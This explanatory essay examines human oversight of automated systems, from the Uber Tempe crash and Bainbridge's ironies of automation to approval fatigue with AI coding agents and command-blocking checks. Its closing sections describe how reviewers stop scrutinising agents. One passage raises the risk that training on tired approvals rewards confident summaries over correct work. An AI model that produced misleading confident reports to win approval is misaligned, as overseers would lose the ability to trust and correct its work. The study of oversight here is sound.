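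One reply to poor oversight is to design it better. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that agencies should test whether reviewers can still spot a system's failures after using it for a long time. Reviewers also need enough time to examine cases and an override they can use in practice. An agency could run such a test by adding a few known errors to reviewers' daily work and counting how many they catch. If they catch almost none, the agency would have evidence, before an applicant is harmed, that its safeguard isn't working.

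Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose dividing oversight among people who check individual outputs, people who monitor results across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system, and people who enforce legal duties. This division suits welfare well because an official reading one woman's application can notice that the program got her tenancy wrong, but can't notice that it wrongly flags women 22 per cent more often than men. Detecting that disparity takes data on hundreds of applicants, and someone must then have the power to stop the system.

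Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to show that using one is appropriate and that its form of oversight works, and then to submit this evidence to democratic review. Amsterdam came close to providing such evidence by testing for bias and comparing the model with caseworkers. It fell short on democratic review because it overruled the welfare recipients' council and only informed the elected council. A vote before the city spent years on the project would have put the recipients' question about who benefits to people with the authority to answer it, though it would not have made the model more accurate.

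## Supervising a car that drives itself

Unlike a welfare official, who can take an hour over a flagged application, someone supervising a self-driving car may have two or three seconds to act, after many hours in which the car needed no help. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while a paid supervisor sat in the driver's seat. It was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

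### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own driving software, along with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. At about 10 p.m. the car was travelling at 44 mph on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

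The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between the next lane and not moving |
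| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software used an object's classification and earlier positions to predict where it would go, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. Suppose a woman is 6 metres from the car's lane, then 5, then 4. Together, these positions suggest that she will soon be in the lane, but if the classification changes at 4 metres, the software keeps only that position and has no evidence that she is moving. The software also assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crossing.

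The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was programmed to wait one second before braking very hard. Uber's engineers had added the delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the supervisor time to take over, but the car gave her no signal that it had begun. When the delay ended, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

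The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software registered the emergency. By a rough calculation, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph if this design had let the brakes immediately reach the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's software disabled it while driving the car because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the scene with a standard Volvo and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a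 lot.

### The person in the driver's seat

Uber relied on the supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, to deal with emergencies. Her job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the driving time, and records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the car hit Herzberg, looked up with one second left, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

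The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. NHPR reports that Vasquez's lawyers gave a different account of the phones. They said she was looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, so she was not watching the road in either account.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and removed the second person so that it could run more cars. The remaining supervisor had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to object if she picked up a phone. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

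Uber had a camera pointing at each supervisor, but managers rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 supervisors breaking the rule against using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

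Uber then addressed most of these failures. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it braked hard even if that could only soften a collision. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. It also installed a camera system that sent an alert to the car and a report to a manager whenever the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

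### One conviction

The crash happened in Maricopa County, but prosecutors in Yavapai County decided whether to charge Uber. Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019) explains that Maricopa had taken part in a public safety campaign with the company. *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019) reports that in March 2019 the Yavapai prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further.

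Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family and taken its test cars off Arizona's roads, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. Psychologists had spent decades studying how well people do that job before she took it.

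### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is about industrial plants and aircraft, where operators increasingly watched machines do work they had once done by hand. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. Operators therefore have to handle the worst situations without the daily practice they used to get from the easy ones.

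An operator who takes over suddenly also knows too little about what has been happening, and in an emergency has no time to find out. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

The supervisor first has to notice that something is wrong. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could stay alert for a rare event for only about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

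Engineers have tended to respond to such problems with more training, stricter procedures or better design. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) argues that these remedies can also worsen the problem they are meant to reduce.

Only part of Bainbridge's argument fits Tempe. The NTSB ruled out inexperience, and swerving or braking for a pedestrian is ordinary driving, so lack of skill was not the problem. The half-hour limit does not fully explain Vasquez's inattention either, since she was already looking down before the car reached a public road. The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely when it rarely fails, which researchers have found among air traffic controllers and in simulated industrial plants. Vasquez had supervised the car on the same route 73 times. Watching television on duty still seriously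 broke the rules, but Uber had reason to expect something like it after catching 18 of her colleagues with phones.

Better software can make a supervised car more dangerous by making its supervisor complacent. The figures below are invented and cover a million hours of driving, in which the car crashes whenever the supervisor misses an emergency that the software can't handle.

| Software | Emergencies | Share the supervisor misses | Crashes |
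|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Better | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 |
| Very good | 100 | 60% | 60 |

The better software causes half as many emergencies as the poor software but four times as many crashes. This is because emergencies are too rare to keep the supervisor alert, but still common enough that the car needs an alert supervisor. The very good software has few crashes, even though the supervisor misses most of the emergencies.

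### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer than drivers have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They were weaker at mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work".

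Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to fade, so she seems to have been too pessimistic about manual control. But the sample was small, and the researchers compared conditions in a simulator instead of following pilots over many years, so the study can't show how much skill any of them had lost. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills if they actively follow the flight while the automation flies. The evidence on whether doctors lose skill when they use AI is similarly mixed.

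Pilots also usually have longer to respond than Vasquez did. Bainbridge thought people could manage slow failures if they had a few minutes to work out what was happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system. In Tempe, Uber instead held back the automatic response to give a person one second to act.

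### Who deserves the blame

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, blame can similarly fall on a human operator who had limited control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A column in The Observer gave Vasquez and the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as examples.

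The idea explains the prosecutions better than it explains the crash. Vasquez had no say in the delayed braking, the disabled Volvo system or the loss of her colleague, and she was the only person convicted. But she could have looked at the road. The Arizona State Law Journal raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect a supervisor to respond instantly, but Vasquez had at least two seconds by the NTSB's estimate. She deserved some of the blame, and if there was an injustice, it was that others received so little of it.

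The philosopher Andreas Matthias had raised the opposite worry in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a manufacturer or an operator responsible for a machine because one of them could predict and control what it did. Matthias argued that if a machine's behaviour changes as it learns from experience, there may be nobody with enough control over it to deserve the blame.

The Tempe crash does not look like such a gap. No one at Uber could have predicted that the software would classify this particular woman as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, but people had decided that it would discard an object's earlier positions and delay braking. Uber also knew that pedestrians crossed in the middle of the road, and it trained supervisors to watch for them. The NTSB expected the company to plan for classification errors even if it couldn't foresee each one. This answer to Matthias works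 as long as developers can limit the harm from errors they can't predict.

In August 2025, a Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo between the driver and Tesla. The car, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, had gone through a junction and hit a parked car and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The jury found him 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

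The jury treated both the driver's distraction and the car's design as causes of the crash, so the driver took only part of the blame. This was easier than it would have been in Tempe's criminal courts, because a civil jury can divide blame by percentage, while prosecutors have to decide whether each party committed a crime. Drivers of partly automated cars can also face criminal charges. In 2022 California prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with manslaughter over a crash that killed two people while Autopilot was on. NHPR describes it as probably the first felony case of its kind.

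### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries passengers in cars with no supervisor on board. According to Waymo, a car in a confusing situation, such as one where traffic cones may or may not close a lane, can send a question to a remote worker. The worker looks at the camera images, then answers the question or suggests a route. The software keeps control of the car and can reject the suggestion.

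This job avoids much of what Bainbridge described. The worker doesn't have to watch an empty road for hours, because the car signals when it needs help and with what. It can often slow down or stop while it waits. But the worker can still make mistakes, as in January 2024, when a Waymo car in San Francisco ran a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction.

The arrangement also fails if the software doesn't detect when it needs help. In Tempe it registered no emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, which would have been too late to ask anyone for help. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A person at the wheel would probably have realised that she was under the car.

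The best crash data come from Waymo itself. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at the company, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the researchers estimated for human drivers in the same areas, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Later figures from Waymo, for more than twice the distance, are similar.

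Companies in the United States have to report such crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check Waymo's figures. The human figures are less certain because they depend on estimates of how people drive in similar places and how many minor crashes they don't report. The 2025 paper also covered too few miles to compare deaths. Roughly 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash over the distance in the paper.

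These results don't show that removing the supervisor makes a car safer. With the "better" software in the invented example, it would raise the number of crashes from 2,000 to 5,000. The benefit arises because the company must first build a car that can brake for itself and stop safely, without relying on a person to step in at the last second. In the example, the unsupervised car would be safer only if its software met fewer than 2,000 emergencies it couldn't handle, or fewer than one every 500 hours. A company that keeps a supervisor can put a car on the road long before it reaches that standard, and may believe that the supervisor makes up the difference.

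### Following an AI agent

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. A person who uses an agent to write software or book travel has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, explanations, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Many agents stop to ask for permission, but users who approve one request after another gradually stop checking what they approve, a pattern researchers call approval fatigue. Even experienced programmers often assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code that passes the tests is correct.

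People can come to trust a system because it has worked so far, whether they have too little to watch, as Vasquez did, or too much, as an agent's user does. The agent's user has the advantage of time, since a programmer can stop an agent and spend the afternoon checking its code before anyone runs it. The pressure to approve quickly comes mostly from wanting to save time, which was the reason for using the agent.

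Unlike Uber's car, an agent may be trained on its users' approvals of earlier versions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired users approve any work that comes with a confident summary, this training will favour confident summaries over correct work, and the next version will be harder to supervise. The paper draws on earlier research and does not test this feedback loop, so how often it occurs is unknown. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise.

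Some of their proposals resemble the way a driverless taxi is supervised. An organisation can decide in advance what an agent may do alone, use other software for checks that need no judgement, and have the agent ask a person only before consequential steps. The person then answers a few specific questions instead of monitoring everything the agent does.

The comparison is weaker for removing the person altogether. A taxi drives on mapped streets towards an agreed destination, and it can usually stop if something goes wrong. An agent that has emailed a client or deleted the only copy of a file can't undo the action by stopping. Waymo could also count injuries over millions of miles to find out whether its cars were safe enough. A firm could similarly test an agent that matches invoices to payments by checking several thousand matches and counting the errors. It can't count errors this way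 for an agent that recommends which market to enter, because it has no record of what would have happened in the markets it didn't choose.

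## When human review improves a machine's decisions

A firm that has counted the errors in its invoice matching can work out whether to pay someone to check the matches. The answer depends on how often the reviewer corrects a wrong match and how often she changes a right one. Gaube and colleagues point out that reviewers can introduce errors and biases of their own, though people who call for human oversight usually have the corrections in mind.

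### Errors corrected and right answers spoiled

Suppose a machine is right with probability p. A reviewer corrects a share d of its errors and spoils a share f of its right answers. Accuracy after review is then

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

The first term is the right answers that she leaves alone, and the second is the errors that she puts right. Review raises accuracy only if (1 − p)d is greater than pf, which means that

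d / f > p / (1 − p)

The table shows how a hypothetical reviewer would affect the results for 10,000 invoices if she corrected 40 per cent of the machine's errors and changed 3 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones.

| | Software right 80% of the time | Software right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Errors she corrects | 800 | 200 |
| Right answers she spoils | 240 | 285 |
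| Right after review | 8,560 (85.6%) | 9,415 (94.15%) |

Her skill is the same in both columns, but the better software gives her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Her ratio of d to f is about 13, which is above the 4 she needs to improve the weaker software's decisions but below the 19 she needs to improve the better software's. Her review stops improving the decisions once the software is right about 93 per cent of the time.

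In Leli and Filskov's study, experienced clinicians' overrides cut a formula's accuracy from 83 to 75 per cent. The clinicians must have replaced at least 8 of every 83 right answers with wrong ones, or about one in ten, and more if they also corrected any errors.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards for effective oversight. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to notice bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy, their word for complementarity, also requires the person to leave good outputs alone, so that the two together do better than either alone. A reviewer who is good at detecting errors can therefore still make the results worse by overriding good outputs.

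The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that correcting an error saves B on average and spoiling a right answer costs C. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay, review is then worthwhile if

d / f > p / (1 − p) × C / B

Suppose software checks 10,000 lifts and is right 95 per cent of the time. The same reviewer corrects 200 errors, all of them dangerous lifts that the software had passed, but wrongly closes 285 safe lifts for a day. If leaving a dangerous lift in service costs £10,000 on average and closing a safe one costs £500, her corrections save £2 million and her mistakes cost £142,500. Accuracy falls, but the review is worth paying for if it costs less than about £186 per lift.

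Both versions assume that d and f stay the same as the software improves. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who rarely sees an error may stop looking, as Uber's supervisor did.

They also assume that somebody can find out which answers were right. Planting known errors in a reviewer's work measures only d. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the test also has to include outputs known to be right. For a decision such as choosing a war memorial, nobody can prepare outputs known to be wrong or known to be right.

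### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported results for people alone, machines alone and the two together. These papers covered 106 experiments and gave 370 effect sizes.

Hedges' g measures each effect as the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, as the first row of the table shows. A negative number means the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

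| Experiments | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Two tasks from a single earlier study illustrate the last two rows. In both, participants saw an AI prediction and then made the decision.

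| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both tasks, so people needed the same ratio of d to f, about 2.7, to improve on it. With birds, they raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, so they corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. With hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. That would explain the pattern, but the analysis did not test it.

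Part of the pattern arises because each combination was compared with whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. When people were better, the combination only had to outperform people working without advice, and advice usually helps. When the AI was better, the combination had to outperform the AI, so people had to recognise the cases it got wrong.

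The result for creating content matters for open-ended decisions because creative tasks also have no fixed list of options. People and AI together did better on average than either alone at these tasks, but that gain rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. The difference between creating and choosing is statistically clear. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the university's announcement of the study, overstates the evidence when it says that combinations were often better than either partner at creative tasks such as generating images and answering questions in a chat. Vaccaro and colleagues think people may supply the idea in creative tasks while AI fills in the routine parts, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

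Dividing a task in advance might therefore work better, but only three of the experiments tried it, and their results were too uncertain to show a benefit. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference on average.

The averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because about 98 per cent of the variation in the main comparison reflected real differences between the results rather than chance. The participants included doctors, students and people doing small online jobs, and the tasks may not resemble ordinary work. The analysis also had to leave out tasks that neither a person nor a machine can do alone, where working together might help most.

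The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most tested systems older than today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same group, found a similar pattern in newer work. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 of the update's effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. Without that test, an experimenter can find that AI improved people's decisions but miss that people made the AI's decisions worse. In the study of Kickstarter ventures, which included the test, adding the best investor's ranking made the best model's forecast worse.

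### Deciding which cases a person should see

A person who reviews every decision a machine makes has many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. A method called learning to defer trains a system to choose which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. The system should pass a case to the person when her expected loss on it, including the cost of her time, is lower than the machine's.

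Suppose a post office has a machine and a clerk who can both read addresses:

| Address | Share of letters | Machine right | Clerk right | Better reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 70% | 99% | 98% | Machine |
| Handwritten | 20% | 90% | 97% | Clerk |
| Water-damaged | 10% | 60% | 55% | Machine |

The machine alone would read 93.3 per cent of addresses correctly, and the clerk alone 93.5 per cent. If the clerk reads only the handwritten addresses and the machine reads the rest, together they get 94.7 per cent right, and she handles a fifth of the letters. The machine should keep the water-damaged letters even though it often misreads them, because the clerk misreads them more often. A simpler rule that passed on every address the machine was unsure of would wrongly send those letters to the clerk.

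Costs can change whether human review is worthwhile. If a misread address costs £5 and the clerk's time costs 20p per letter, the expected loss on a handwritten letter is 50p with the machine and 35p with the clerk, including her time. If her time cost 40p, the expected loss with the clerk would rise to 55p, and the letter should be left to the machine.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) cites papers by Madras and colleagues (2018) and by Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as examples of learning to defer. The mammogram programs in Sweden and Germany used a simpler version that sorted by the program's score alone. A full version also has to estimate how well the radiologist would do on each image.

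To make that estimate, engineers need an agreed measure of loss and many similar past cases, each with the person's decision and an outcome label that shows whether it was right. Open-ended decisions often lack one of these. A government facing a new disease has no records of similar cases, and a family that disagrees about whether an elderly mother should live alone has no agreed measure of loss.

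Even with good records, the system can hand a case to a person only if its data indicate that the person would do better. It would keep the case of Meehl's professor because its data don't include his broken leg. Someone who hears about the leg therefore needs a way to step in without being asked.

The method also assumes that the person will be as accurate as she was in the records. If the clerk used to read a mixture of letters and now reads only bad handwriting, she may get tired and make more mistakes. The post office would have to keep measuring her accuracy after the change.

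### Distrust and deference

Many organisations worry that staff will ignore a good machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. *A Double-Edged Algorithm Attitude* describes findings that people tolerate an algorithm's errors less than a person's. The hospital that dropped Goldberg's rule because of its obvious mistakes seems to have reacted this way.

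In a later paper, Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing only small adjustments also limits the damage a bad one can do, but it prevents the large correction that a case like the broken leg would justify.

People can also defer too much. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, PNAS Nexus) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with its five answers marked correct or incorrect and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw one with only one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also randomly told each teacher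 that the suggested grade came from either a colleague or an AI system.

The table shows how far the teachers' own grades were from the fair grade, on average.

| Suggested grade | From a colleague | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 3 points too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought the suggestion came from AI rather than a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the error that remained when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's. The label made no clear difference when the suggestion was too lenient, although the estimate is imprecise. Teachers also corrected their colleagues' grades poorly, finishing well over a point away from the fair grade even with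 the marked answers in front of them.

The researchers suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence in an AI grader. That is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, which put the AI below the colleague in ability in both situations. Teachers also gave these ratings after they had graded, so the ratings can't establish what caused the grades. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

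The experiment was a short survey with nothing at stake for a real student, and each teacher graded only one exercise. In ordinary grading, teachers don't get a list of which answers are correct, which could make them either rely more on the suggestion or read the work for themselves.

Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas the Greek teachers knew nothing about the AI grader's record. This may be why one group trusted the machine too little and the other too much. Simply telling reviewers to be more suspicious, or more trusting, is unlikely to solve either problem, because it tends to raise or lower both d and f. For example, a more suspicious invoice reviewer might correct 60 per cent of errors instead of 40, but spoil 9 per cent of right answers instead of 3. If the software is right 80 per cent of the time, accuracy after review would fall from 85.6 to 84.8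 per cent.

### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent may ask its user dozens or hundreds of times a day for permission to run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a reviewer who read every line might also approve nearly all of them, so the high approval rate alone does not prove approval fatigue.

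Anthropic tested users' attention more directly by hiring 1,053 people for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 participants, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

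The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the problem. Even people who had seen few requests approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. Some may not have understood what they were approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that gaps in the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had included too little information. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

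Many users no longer review commands at all. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than greater trust in the agent. A company that took a high approval rate as a sign of trust could give an agent more freedom for the wrong reason.

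*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned when to step in, though the data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

Anthropic's alternative is software that checks each command and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so having a person check everything the software passed would have stopped few more of them. In August 2026 Anthropic made this check the default for most individual and team subscribers. The agent goes back to asking the user for approval if the software blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in a session.

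These results favour a product that Anthropic sells. The testers were also not protecting their own work, so they may have been less careful than usual. The experiment measured only d, so software that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent, and the article doesn't report what share of harmless commands the check blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

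### Judging first and approving less often

Mitchell and colleagues draw on research in automation and psychology to propose remedies for poor oversight of agents. They do not test these remedies, so most of the evidence comes from other sources.

One remedy is for the reviewer to record her own decision before she sees the machine's, which should stop the machine's answer from becoming her starting point. The organisation then also has a record of every time she changed her mind, and can use it to estimate d and f if it later learns the right answers. The German mammogram program partly did this, showing an alert only after the radiologist had judged the image normal. But the trial with farm analysts suggests that judging first gives limited protection, since 60 per cent of those who had stated a view gave it up when the agent argued against it.

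Judging first also removes much of the time the AI saves. If a teacher must grade every essay before seeing the AI's grade, the AI has not reduced her marking. A school could instead ask her to grade a random tenth of the essays before seeing the AI's grades, and use the results to decide how closely to check the rest.

Another remedy is to ask for fewer, more consequential approvals. A person can approve an agent's plan instead of every command, or review the finished work as a whole. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. Users may read plans more carefully, but plans also give them more to disagree with, so the higher rejection rate isn't evidence that they catch more errors. Even a good plan doesn't guarantee a good result, because the agent may depart from it.

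Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where its actions can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut approval requests by 84 per cent. The sandbox protects the user only if the developers have set its boundary correctly. Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The remaining requests also need to explain what an action would do, such as which files it would delete.

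Managers could watch for signs that reviewers have stopped paying attention, such as faster approvals with no change in the approval rate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to meet the measure without paying attention. For example, if a manager checks how long each request stays open, a reviewer can leave one open while she does something else.

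Reviewers also need a reason to keep trying. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the kinds of answers the AI tended to misjudge.

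Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and a way to share examples with other tutors made it less lonely, but neither removed their doubts about whether the work mattered. The study was small and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, but it points to a practical obstacle to getting better at reviewing, because the tutors got almost none of the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good intuition.

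Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without the machine, to keep the skills that Bainbridge expected to fade. Nobody seems to have tested whether such practice helps people catch an AI agent's errors. A programmer who writes her own code every Friday may stay good at spotting a dangerous command when she reads it, but she may still miss one because she has stopped reading carefully by the fiftieth request of the day.
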